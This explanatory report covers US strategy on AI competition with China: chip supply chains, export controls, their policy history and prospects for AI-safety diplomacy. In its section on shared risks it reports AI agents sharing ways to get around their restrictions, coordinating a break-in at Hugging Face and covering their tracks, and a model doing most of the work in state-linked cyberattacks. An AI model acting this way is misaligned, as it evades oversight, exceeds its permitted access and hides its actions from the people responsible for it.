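# US strategy toward AI competition with China and the room for diplomacy on AI risk

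## What are the United States and China competing over, and which AI risks do they share?

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Since about 2017 successive American governments have tried to stay ahead by investing at home, coordinating with allies, and limiting the chips and chipmaking tools that Chinese firms can buy. The dangers of the technology have meanwhile become a subject of diplomacy between the two countries. Before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, the Atlantic Council (2026), in *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI*, wrote that worry about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of their agenda. (American official usage has since changed. On 29 September Trump signed an order, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) summarises, to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence",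 or SI.)

### What each side wants

Both governments want military strength, economic growth and influence over the technology that other countries use. Armed forces can use AI to search satellite images for targets, steer drones when jamming cuts the radio link, and plan faster than an opponent. Technology companies' spending gives a sense of the economic stakes. *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (ABC News, 2026) cites the International Energy Agency's figure of more than $400 billion in capital spending by five large technology companies in 2025, with a further 75% increase to come in 2026. Supplying technology to other countries brings influence because they come to depend on it. A country that runs its ministries and hospitals on American chips and cloud services has to take American rules about them into account, and the same would be true of Chinese chips and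 services.

Both countries openly seek to lead in AI. In 2017 China's State Council set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and the Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Beijing also wants to stop depending on foreign suppliers for critical technologies, an effort led by the electronics company Huawei, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026).

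American companies now have the strongest models and own most of the world's AI computing power. McGuire judges in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that China is equal or ahead in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity generation. He is arguing for chip controls, and that argument is stronger if chips are the only American advantage.

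### Compute and the firms that make it

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models. To train a model, a developer feeds it enormous amounts of text and other data, and after each batch the chips calculate small corrections to billions of internal numbers. Thousands of chips do this together for weeks or months. The finished model also uses compute for every answer, and far more when it works for hours on a task than when it replies to a question. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. By McGuire's figures, the compute used to train one has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, doubling about every six months.

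Compute is also easier for governments to restrict than data or ideas, because it comes from physical hardware that a handful of factories make and customs officers can stop.

The chain begins with chip design. An AI chip performs far more calculations at once than an ordinary processor. Nvidia, a California company, dominates the field. In the last quarter of 2025, it shipped computing capacity equal to 2.96 million of its H100 chips, 65.5% of the total for the five suppliers in Voronoi's *Ranked*. Google shipped the equivalent of 976,000 H100s, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000, and Huawei, China's leading designer, 132,000. These figures are based on each chip's peak speed, and performance in real work can fall well short of it. Huawei's Ascend 910C has specifications close to the H100's, but researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek concluded that it performs only 60% as well. Huawei now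 expects its Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of its original target, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

Nvidia and AMD own no chip factories, so they send their designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which forms the circuits on silicon wafers. The industry labels each generation of this process in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means more transistors in the same area. TSMC began production at 7 nm in 2018 and now makes chips at 2 nm. Chinese manufacturers, the main one being SMIC, had not got past 7 nm by June 2026 (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026, *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*). TSMC also packages the chips, placing the processor beside its memory on a thin silicon layer full of fine wiring. Epoch AI (2026) estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip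 Components Explorer* that four American designers use 80–85% of TSMC's capacity for this packaging.

The memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), consists of stacked chips that deliver data quickly enough to keep the processor busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States are the only companies that supply it to the American designers. By the end of 2025, HBM accounted for about two-thirds of what those designers spent on components. China used to buy a lot of it. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new American controls closed the market.

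If an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis is right, the effect on Huawei was severe. According to the estimate, which McGuire reports, Huawei could obtain as many as 1.5 million processor dies (the bare pieces of silicon) in 2025 but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked HBM. The 910C uses two dies, which explains only part of the difference. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that in November 2026 still no Chinese maker had HBM in volume, though Huawei was shipping some from a source it did not name.

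Making any advanced chip, whether processor or memory, requires lithography machines, which use light to transfer a circuit pattern from a stencil-like mask onto the wafer. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and can reach 7 nm if the manufacturer exposes the same layer several times. Anything much finer requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes a commercial EUV machine, which has more than 100,000 components. In 2019 the United States pushed the Netherlands to block a sale to China, and no EUV machine has entered China since. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, though the Dutch government announced export restrictions in 2023 and later widened them. According to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026), China produces five lithography machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

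Estimates differ on how long this step will hold China back. The Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex has shown a prototype EUV light source and promises a commercial product in three to five years. The experts consulted for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, noted that China had previously announced an older type of machine, and he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. Low and colleagues base their estimate on ASML's history. The company shipped its first EUV tools in 2006, but chipmakers didn't begin commercial production with them until 2019, so China could have a working light source many years before its factories can use EUV commercially. Their baseline estimate for commercial Chinese EUV is the late 2030s, though they allow that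 state support and the chance to copy ASML's route could bring it forward.

The chain ends at the data centres, where companies install tens of thousands of chips with the power, cooling and networking to run them as one machine. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute, and Chinese companies together owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips. It also leaves out computing power rented from data centres abroad (remote access), so Chinese developers can use more compute than they own.

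### How an export control works

American companies lead at the two ends of this chain, in design and in data centres. Firms in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands run the most advanced factories and make the lithography machines and most of the memory. American export controls on AI hardware therefore have to cover goods that may never enter the United States.

The licence is the basic tool of US export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Whether a company needs a licence to export an item depends on how BIS classifies it, where it is going, who will receive it and how it will be used. When a licence is required, the company's chance of getting one depends heavily on the review policy. Officials judge each application on its merits under case-by-case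 review, but refuse by default under a "presumption of denial". The government can loosen a control just by changing the review policy, as BIS did in January 2026 when it opened case-by-case review to applications for Nvidia's H200 chip.

The Entity List restricts exports to named foreign organisations. For most of them, an exporter needs a licence even for items that could otherwise go to their country freely. *Export Restrictions Imposed on 36 Entities*, a trade-law notice, describes a single round of listings made on several grounds. Some companies might have passed goods on to Huawei, some had helped send American electronics to Iran for military drones, and others had a part in human rights abuses in Xinjiang. For all of them, BIS required a licence for every item under its regulations, with a presumption of denial.

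Neither tool would stop a Taiwanese factory from selling a Taiwanese chip to Huawei. For that BIS has the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods that foreign companies make with American technology or tools. The version that BIS wrote in August 2020, *Commerce Department Consolidates and Clarifies the Foreign Made Direct Product Rules* explains, had Huawei and its affiliates as its main target. It has two parts, which the Bureau of Industry and Security sets out in *Foreign Direct Product Rules*:

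- The item must be the direct product of specified American technology or software, or come from a plant whose major equipment is such a product.
- The seller must know that a company with a particular footnote on the Entity List is a party to the deal, or that the item will go into something which that company makes, buys or orders.

When both conditions are met, the seller needs an American licence, even for an unfinished wafer. The first is easy to meet because advanced chip factories everywhere use American equipment. A buyer can get around the second by hiding behind an intermediary. By McGuire's account, TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls.

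The rule dates from 1959, and *Out of Control*, a comment in the Chicago Journal of International Law, argues that its recent growth strains both international and American law, while companies have little chance of stopping it in court. There is also a practical objection to any export control, which the Congressional Research Service raises in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. If a foreign seller offers the same goods, the control fails and American firms lose the business. Preventing this would require persuading many governments for most products, but the only seller of EUV machines is Dutch, so the United States had to persuade only the Dutch government.

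### Risks that cross borders

The first shared risk is an accident or loss of control, in which an AI system does something that its developers did not intend and cannot readily stop. In the spring of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) turned a defunct German software wiki into a message board, where they posted about 18,000 times and shared ways to get around their restrictions (Khalid, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*). Later, nearly 700 of the company's agents coordinated a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and covered their tracks. Khalid points out that no Chinese model, laboratory or engineer was involved in either incident. Nothing about the first incident would have prevented the agents from using a Chinese website instead of a German one.

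Criminals and terrorists can also misuse a system that works exactly as its makers intended. In 2024 fraudsters used AI-generated likenesses of company executives on a video call to trick a Hong Kong employee of the British engineering firm Arup into sending them about $25 million. The graver worry is that AI could help such people make weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s and failed, largely because it lacked the skill, and a capable model might give a similar group some of that skill.

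AI-enabled cyberattacks are already happening. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reported in November 2025 that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to target about thirty organisations, and that the model had done most of the work itself.

The best-known example of a mistake that could have caused military escalation predates modern AI. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An AI system that interprets radar and satellite data could make a similar error, and if commanders have come to rely on its speed, they may not leave anyone time to question it.

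Washington and Beijing share more interest in reducing some of these risks than others. One test is whether a government would still want to prevent the harm if it fell only on its rival. Neither side could count on an engineered disease or a runaway AI system harming only the other, so both have reason to prevent them. Their interests in cyberattacks are mixed. Both governments would like fewer attacks by criminals and stray AI agents, and before the September talks the United States wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring AI-directed attacks, according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). But each also has intelligence services that break into the other's networks and benefit from its weak defences. Neither government wants an accidental war, yet either may want the other to fear one, because fear deters. Chinese developers see a shortage of compute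 in China as a threat, but American policy is intended to cause that shortage.

### Track one and track two

Diplomats distinguish two channels for such discussions. Track one means talks between governments. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese Vice-Premier, He Lifeng, held such talks on 20 September 2026 and agreed to continue discussing AI safety. They also proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, as Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Officials speak guardedly in track one talks because they can commit their governments. The former US officials in Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, favour safety talks partly because the talks offer insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can presumably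 see the same opportunity to learn about the United States.

Track two means talks between unofficial experts, such as scientists, retired officials and scholars. One example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have brought together leading Chinese and Western computer scientists since 2023. Participants cannot make binding commitments, but they can try out ideas that a serving official could not yet propose. An American proposal from September 2026 would ask American and Chinese AI laboratories to "police themselves" and share information, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. It fits neither track well, because competing companies would do much of the talking at their governments' request.

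## Where did the American strategy come from?

From the 1970s until the mid-2010s, American governments pursued engagement with China. They promoted trade, admitted Chinese students and supported China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001. Officials had several reasons, including the hope that a richer and better-connected China would support the existing international order and perhaps liberalise at home.

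Chip policy was loose in the same years. Khan (2020), in *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites a 2002 finding by Congress's auditors that the United States approved most applications to export chipmaking tools to China, even though it aimed to keep China at least two generations, or three to four years, behind the best chipmaking. Exporters needed fewer licences over time, and in 2016 the government took an important class of etching machine off the control list. In 2018 companies filed only seven applications to sell chipmaking tools to China, and BIS approved them all. American sales of those tools to China more than doubled between 2014 and 2019.

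### How Washington read China's plans

In May 2015 China's State Council published Made in China 2025, a plan for ten industries that included robots, aircraft and chips. It set targets for Chinese suppliers to provide 40% of core components and materials by 2020 and 70% by 2025. Beijing presented this as ordinary industrial upgrading, on the model of Germany's Industrie 4.0. American officials saw a plan to learn from foreign companies and then replace them, with state money covering the losses. Chips worried them most, because China imported most of those it used and was spending heavily to change that. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* dates China's wish to do without foreign chipmaking tools to long before the United States began to use export controls widely, so the ambition was not a reaction to them.

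The United States first responded by blocking Chinese purchases of chip companies. Barack Obama blocked the sale of the American business of Aixtron, a German maker of chipmaking equipment, in December 2016, and Donald Trump blocked the sale of Lattice Semiconductor nine months later.

Military-civil fusion, the Chinese leadership's programme for moving technology, people and money between civilian industry and the armed forces, caused more alarm. Xi Jinping became chair of a new commission to run it in January 2017. Many American officials concluded that any sale to a Chinese company could end up helping the military. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo told Silicon Valley executives in January 2020 that Chinese law required companies and researchers to share technology with the military.

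Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), that Americans were mistaking China's goal of military-civil fusion for an accomplished fact. China's defence industry had long shut out private firms, and Beijing was trying to draw them in with funds and contracts, with uneven results.

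The disagreement mattered for export policy. If Pompeo was right, only a ban on all Chinese buyers would keep a technology from the army. If Kania and Laskai were right, BIS could block only the companies that did military work, but it would have to know which ones those were, and a firm with military customers has good reason to hide them. In 2020 BIS took a middle course. It widened its military end-user rule to cover, as Khan describes it, any person or entity whose activities support military uses, and it applied a presumption of denial. Companies with no such ties could still buy, provided that exporters and officials could tell them apart.

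China's State Council then published its AI plan in July 2017. The plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020 and make major breakthroughs by 2025, on the way to its 2030 goal. It also called for a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) by 2030. In November 2017, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, predicted that China would catch up by 2020 and be ahead by 2025.

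Jeffrey Ding, a researcher at Oxford, thought the threat was overstated. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), he compared the two countries on hardware, data, research and commercial activity. He scored China at 17 and the United States at 33, with China ahead only in data. Ding's assessment has held up better than Schmidt's forecast, since American companies still had the strongest models at the end of 2026. It is harder to say whether the alarm was a mistake, because it led to the chip controls, which may be part of the reason China is still behind.

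### The 2017 strategy and the 2018 laws

The Trump administration made the change of policy official in its December 2017 National Security Strategy. The White House fact sheet, reproduced in the American Institute in Taiwan's *President Donald J. Trump Announces a National Security Strategy* (2017), groups China with Russia as "revisionist powers" that use technology, propaganda and coercion against American interests. Every president since Nixon had assumed that engagement would transform China before China could upend the global order, according to CNAS's *Trump's NSS takes a harder line on China* (2017), and the new strategy dropped that assumption.

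The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston disputed this history in *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China* (2019). He argued that earlier presidents had rarely made a democratic China their main goal, so China's failure to democratize could not prove that engagement had failed. The new policy still continued under Joe Biden. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, told the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace that the turn to competition had begun in Trump's first term.

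The main innovation on technology was the idea of a "national security innovation base", meaning the companies, universities and laboratories whose knowledge gives the country its military and economic edge. Protecting it meant scrutinizing investment as well as guarding weapons secrets, because a Chinese fund that bought 10% of a start-up might learn as much as a spy, and existing rules hardly covered such a purchase. USITO's *Trump Administration Releases National Security Strategy* notes that the administration wanted tighter reviews by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the interagency body that can examine foreign purchases of American firms and recommend that the president block them.

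Congress acted on both exports and investment in August 2018, in a single defence act:

- The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) gave the export control system a permanent legal basis. It also told the Commerce Department to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that were essential to national security and not yet under control.
- The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) let CFIUS review some investments that gave a foreigner a minority stake without control, including stakes in companies with critical technologies.

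Parts of both laws depended on Commerce identifying technologies under ECRA. Once it identified one, exporters might need a licence to send it abroad, and CFIUS could require foreign investors to report minority stakes in companies that made it. Commerce identified none, so both provisions went largely unused. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created in the same defence act, complained in its *Blueprint for Action* (2021) that Commerce had yet to name any technologies. The department's advisory committee on the subject had not met between June 2018 and May 2020.

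### What the company cases taught

While that process stalled, the administration used its existing powers against individual Chinese companies, and officials saw how much damage losing American technology could do.

ZTE, a maker of telecoms equipment, pleaded guilty in 2017 to shipping American goods to Iran. In April 2018 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) found that the company had lied about punishing the staff responsible, and it barred American firms from supplying ZTE for seven years. Because ZTE depended on American chips, it stopped its main operations within weeks. Trump then announced that he was working with Xi to get the company back into business, and BIS lifted the ban in July after ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion and replace its board. The case revealed China's dependence on American chips, but it also suggested to Beijing that an American president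 might trade away export controls.

BIS placed Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed maker of memory chips, on the Entity List in October 2018 over the alleged theft of trade secrets from Micron. The company had just built a $6 billion plant. On the day of the announcement, staff of the American toolmaker Applied Materials "packed up and left", Khan reports, and engineers from two other American firms and ASML soon followed. Japanese toolmakers said they would not step in. Fujian Jinhua halted operations in 2019, and in 2024 an American judge acquitted it of the criminal charges. The plant could not run without toolmakers from a few friendly countries, and the listing was enough to make them leave.

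Huawei was larger and harder to hurt. It had stockpiled American components for a year before BIS listed it in May 2019. American design software firms then had to stop serving it, and China's leading supplier could not replace them. A representative of the supplier said that asking it to do so was like asking a carmaker for aeroplanes or rockets. But TSMC could keep supplying the company until 2020, when BIS applied the foreign direct product rule to Huawei. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% the following year. Officials learned that they could restrict a Taiwanese factory's sales because it used American machines.

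In September 2020, BIS told American toolmakers that they needed licences to supply SMIC because the company sold chips to the Chinese military. In December, BIS added SMIC to the Entity List, with a presumption of denial for licences covering equipment needed only for chips at 10 nm or below.

The most consequential step against SMIC had already happened in the Netherlands. SMIC had ordered an EUV machine from ASML in 2018, and ASML said it had the necessary export licence. A backlog delayed delivery, and the licence expired. Under American pressure, the Dutch government did not renew it, though it did not formally refuse either, and SMIC was left without the machine. In 2021, van Gerven reported in *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China* that the renewal was still under review, with no date for a decision.

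Khan concludes that an earlier ban backfired. In 2015 BIS cut several Chinese supercomputing centres off from Intel's Xeon processors. China built the Sunway TaihuLight with processors of its own design, and it was the world's most powerful supercomputer from 2016 to 2018. China had been developing that line of processors since the 2000s, so the ban may have sped up the change more than it caused it. The contrast with Fujian Jinhua suggests why analysts came to prefer controls on chipmaking tools. A country that can design processors and has a factory to make them can replace foreign ones, but it cannot quickly replace the machines in the factory.

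### Ideas that future officials brought with them

None of these cases established what Washington was competing for. Sullivan and Campbell (2019) tried to do so in *Competition Without Catastrophe*. Jake Sullivan had been Vice-President Biden's national security adviser, and Kurt Campbell had run Asia policy in Obama's State Department. They accepted that engagement was over but thought its critics were about to repeat its main error, the belief that the United States could transform China. Some advocates of competition now expected pressure to make China give in or collapse. Sullivan and Campbell expected neither, and wanted stable coexistence on terms that favoured American interests rather than a final victory.

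Campbell and Sullivan favoured tighter limits on technology trade and investment, but only for technologies that mattered to national security or human rights, and in consultation with industry and other governments. They warned that wholesale restrictions might split the world's technology into separate blocs and cut the United States off from talent and knowledge. They thought Washington should compete first and then offer to cooperate on shared dangers. It should also refuse linkage, meaning American concessions on other issues in return for China's help on a global problem. In January 2021 Sullivan became President Biden's national security adviser and Campbell became his coordinator for the Indo-Pacific.

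The idea of singling out compute, which their essay did not do, came largely from CSET, a research centre that Jason Matheny, a former intelligence research official, had founded in 2019. Ben Buchanan set it out in *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, which CSET published in August 2020. In his account, machine learning has three ingredients: algorithms, data to learn from, and the computing power that runs the algorithms on the data. A government that wants to slow a rival can try to withhold one of them, and compute is the obvious candidate because it is physical hardware.

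Buchanan also drew on new evidence that compute mattered more than most people thought. In January 2020 researchers at OpenAI, some of whom later founded Anthropic, published "scaling laws", which described how a language model's errors fall predictably as its developers increase the compute, data and size of the model. GPT-3, a much larger model than its predecessors, followed in May. In a late-2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he recalled entering the White House in 2021 with hypotheses about compute that he believed but could not prove. He said his colleagues Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan, Teddy Collins and Chris McGuire shared them. McGuire now argues for chip controls at the Council on Foreign Relations. Buchanan's essay and Khan's studies predate the controls, so he did not supply the reasoning afterwards, though as a participant in the policy he may overstate his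 own foresight.

Khan turned the idea into a plan in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021). He looked for "chokepoints", inputs that China needed for advanced chips and that only the United States and its allies produced, and put lithography machines first. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC was then making a small number of chips at 14 nm, three generations and six years behind the 5 nm leaders. Khan estimated that if allied controls held China to chips older than 16 nm, those chips would cost about five times as much as the best available for the same performance. If the controls also denied China 28 nm production, its chips would cost thirteen times as much.

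Khan wanted China to keep importing AI chips. If Chinese factories could not make advanced chips, Chinese firms would depend on imports, and the United States and its allies could refuse sales for uses such as nuclear weapons design or mass surveillance while allowing ordinary commerce. He also warned the United States against acting alone, because American firms would lose the revenue that pays for their research. The October 2022 controls went further by also restricting sales of advanced AI chips to civilian buyers.

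### The National Security Commission on AI

The NSCAI delivered its final report in March 2021. Schmidt chaired the commission, and its fifteen members included Matheny and executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, companies that stood to gain from federal spending on AI. The commission warned that China might overtake the United States within a decade. According to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*, it asked for $40 billion to expand AI research and called the sum a "modest down payment". It also wanted a tax credit for chip factories and a new White House council under the vice-president to coordinate technology policy.

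The commission's best-known goal was for the United States to stay two generations ahead of China in making chips. By Khan's count, the world's leading factories were already three generations ahead, but they were in Taiwan and South Korea. The United States had about a tenth of the world's chipmaking capacity, and no factory there could make the most advanced chips for outside customers such as Nvidia. To reach the goal, it had to build factories at home as well as hold China back, which explains why the commission treated investment and export controls as one policy.

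The commission was more cautious about controls than the goal might suggest. It thought restricting algorithms would be useless because, as Schmidt put it in Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021), they inevitably spread across borders. It also opposed sweeping limits on general-purpose chips, which would hurt American companies more than they helped. In its view, a good control would target an area where China was weak and American firms had little to lose, account for how long China would need to develop a substitute, and have the support of every ally that made the same product. Even then, the purpose was to slow a competitor, because no control would stop one for good.

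The commission's main target was therefore lithography. It urged the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to adopt a presumption of denial for EUV machines and also for immersion machines, the most advanced DUV tools, which put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines. The existing control list covered machines that could print features of 45 nm or less, and it calculated this size as the wavelength of the light times 0.35, divided by the numerical aperture (a measure of the widest angle at which the lens can focus light). Khan calculated that the best immersion machines came out at 193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35, or 50 nm, so the list did not cover them, even though factories could use them to make 7 nm chips. In June 2026, the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* still described Chinese purchases of immersion machines as a critical gap in the controls.

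The commission cited Khan's work in support of this recommendation, and CSET's founder was a commissioner, so the commission and Khan did not reach the same conclusion about lithography independently. Their agreement does show how quickly a small group's analysis became mainstream advice.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) called for "targeted disentanglement" from China in sensitive sectors, while trade and research continued in others. It also proposed a regular high-level dialogue with China on emerging technologies, where the two governments could explore joint work on problems such as climate change and raise concerns about particular uses of AI. The commission's order of steps resembled Sullivan and Campbell's. It wanted the United States to invest, protect its technology and work with allies first, so that it could cooperate "from a position of strength".

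### Objections to the competition itself

By the autumn of 2020, the argument over chip tools had produced three camps, which Layton (2020) labelled "no restrictions", "balanced approach" and "technology decoupling" in *The Art of Balancing Economic and National Security*. Some critics objected that all three camps took the rivalry with China for granted.

The Quincy Institute's *Neo-Primacy and the Pitfalls of US Strategy Toward China* (2020) argued that "competition" was a polite name for an attempt to preserve American dominance. It counted Sullivan and members of the Trump administration among the advocates of this approach. The objection applies to the two-generation goal, because a country that wants to stay ahead, rather than just be secure, has to respond to every advance its rival makes and can't say how much is enough. Sullivan and Campbell would have answered that they sought coexistence,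 but they wanted it on favourable terms, and China's leaders had no reason to accept those terms as permanent.

Other critics focused on the language of an "AI race". Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, researchers at Cambridge, argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that this language could do harm even if nobody was racing yet. Officials who believe that a rival is racing towards a decisive advantage will put speed before safety and see openness as a weakness. The rival hears them, concludes that it is in a race and speeds up, which seems to confirm the original fear. In *Beyond the AI Arms Race* (2018), Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding made the related argument that one side's progress need not be the other's loss, because AI is a general-purpose technology with mostly civilian uses and American and Chinese researchers and companies gain from each other's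 work.

Zwetsloot and Toner both joined CSET soon afterwards and worked alongside the people designing the chip controls. Wanting to keep a few lithography machines out of China is compatible, up to a point, with thinking it dangerous to call the whole relationship a race. But China's leaders had to judge American intentions by what the United States did as well as what it said, and denying China the machines for making advanced chips would look to them like part of a race.

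## How were investment, alliances and export controls meant to work together?

By the spring of 2022 the Biden administration, with Sullivan and Campbell in the White House, had a formula for competing with China.

### Invest, align, compete

At George Washington University in May 2022, Secretary of State Antony Blinken summed up the strategy as "invest, align, compete" (Blinken 2022, *The (Biden) Administration's Approach to the People's Republic of China*). The government would pay for research, factories and training at home, coordinate its policies with allies, and draw on both to compete with China. The United States would "shape the strategic environment around Beijing" rather than count on changing China's behaviour directly. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) noted that this made it a policy mainly about actors other than China.

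Blinken argued for investment by noting that the federal government spent less than half as large a share of the economy on research as it had sixty years earlier. The United States had fallen from first to ninth in research and development as a share of GDP, while China had climbed from eighth to second. His example of working with allies was the Trade and Technology Council, where American and European officials coordinated export controls and the screening of foreign investment. He placed new export controls under the "compete" part of the strategy, along with better protection for university research and sensitive data.

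He also listed subjects on which he wanted to work with Beijing, including climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons, the drug trade and food supplies. He did not include AI, which he mentioned only as a field that Beijing was determined to lead. But he said that no country should withhold progress on existential problems because of other disagreements, a position Sullivan and Campbell had recommended.

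### As large a lead as possible

In a September 2022 speech devoted to the technology side of the strategy, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) described four pillars: investment in science and technology, skilled people, protection of American technology, and alliances. Two weeks later, a moderator asked the White House official Tarun Chhabra how the summer's subsidies and the new presidential orders fitted together, and Chhabra answered with the same four pillars (Brookings, 2022). CSIS's *Schrödinger’s Cat Emerges from the Bag* described some of the speech at the time as "old, even well-worn", but the passage on export controls was new.

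Until then, Sullivan said, the United States had used a "sliding scale" and tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead. Officials could approve the sale of a chip or machine to China once the leading factories had moved well past it, so China could buy better technology as the frontier advanced. Sullivan now said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. The NSCAI had recommended a lead of two generations eighteen months earlier, but Sullivan set no figure, so officials could treat any Chinese advance as grounds for another control.

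He justified the change by suggesting that 80% of success might depend on 20% of technologies, and he named three families: computing (including AI), biotechnology and clean energy. He also said Western controls during the war in Ukraine had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment. He argued that controls could therefore hurt an adversary as well as prevent a dangerous sale. Russia was a weak precedent for China, which has a large electronics industry and far more money to spend on replacements. BIS issued its controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China the next month.

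### Why each part needed the others

The administration never published the whole mechanism in one place, but officials described its parts in speeches. An export control denies Chinese companies something they cannot yet make. They will work on a substitute, so the control only delays them, but a delay can matter a great deal in AI. If the compute used for frontier models grows 4.2-fold a year, as it has since 2018, a developer whose compute does not grow for two years ends up with about one-eighteenth of what the leaders use.

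Export controls widen the gap with China only if the leaders keep advancing, which requires research, factories, electricity and skilled people. Investment was meant to supply these. The controls also delay China only as long as nobody else sells it the same product, and the alliances were meant to prevent such sales.

Sullivan later described how officials judged a proposed control. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan at the Brookings Institution* (2024), he gave at least four questions that they asked:

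- Is the technology, or will it become, foundational to national security?
- Where does the United States have a distinct advantage that rivals are trying hard to close, and where is it behind and open to coercion?
- Do rivals have an immediate substitute, either their own or from a third country?
- How broad and deep a coalition could Washington build around the control, and could it sustain one?

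Export controls on EUV lithography machines do well on this test, because China has no working substitute and the only seller is Dutch. Controls on the ordinary chips used in cars and washing machines would fail the third question, because many factories make them, including some in China.

Investment, alliances and export controls each depended on the others. With controls alone, the United States would have slowed China while still depending on Taiwan for its own best chips, and it would have had little to show for the delay when China caught up. Without allies, foreign toolmakers could have taken the orders that American ones had to refuse, so American companies would have lost revenue with little effect on China. And if the government had relied on subsidies without controls, Chinese developers could have bought the better chips that American research produced, so the investment would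 have helped China as well as the United States.

### Money for factories, with conditions

The main investment in chips was the CHIPS and Science Act, which Biden signed in the summer of 2022 and which provided $52 billion for semiconductor manufacturing and research. According to Sullivan, that was more than the Manhattan Project cost, adjusted for inflation. The government wanted to "crowd in" private capital by paying part of the cost of factories that companies would otherwise have built elsewhere.

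The law also had what Sullivan called guardrails, which barred companies that took the money from then making investments in China that undermined American security. Without this condition, a grant towards a plant in Arizona could have freed a company's own funds for a plant in China. The condition therefore served some of the same purpose as an export control.

The science half of the act fared worse. It authorised what Sullivan called the largest one-year percentage increase in federal funding for basic research in seventy years, but Congress had to appropriate the money separately. In October 2024 Sullivan said that it still had not done so, while China was raising its science and technology budget by 10% a year. The strategy relied on research to extend the lead that the export controls protected.

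The administration also wanted to watch investment in both directions. In September 2022, Biden told CFIUS to consider whether a foreign purchase would affect American technological leadership or expose Americans' data. American investment in China was a newer concern. An American venture fund could give a Chinese AI start-up capital, contacts and advice without exporting anything that needed a licence. Sullivan said officials were working out an approach to investments that export controls would miss, and they were still working on it in April 2023.

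### Persuading the allies

The NSCAI had advised Washington to persuade allies before imposing controls. The administration instead announced its October 2022 controls first and then brought in the other toolmaking countries. The Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chipmaking tools in 2023. Sullivan (2023), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, said at Brookings that April that key allies had "followed suit, consistent with their own security concerns".

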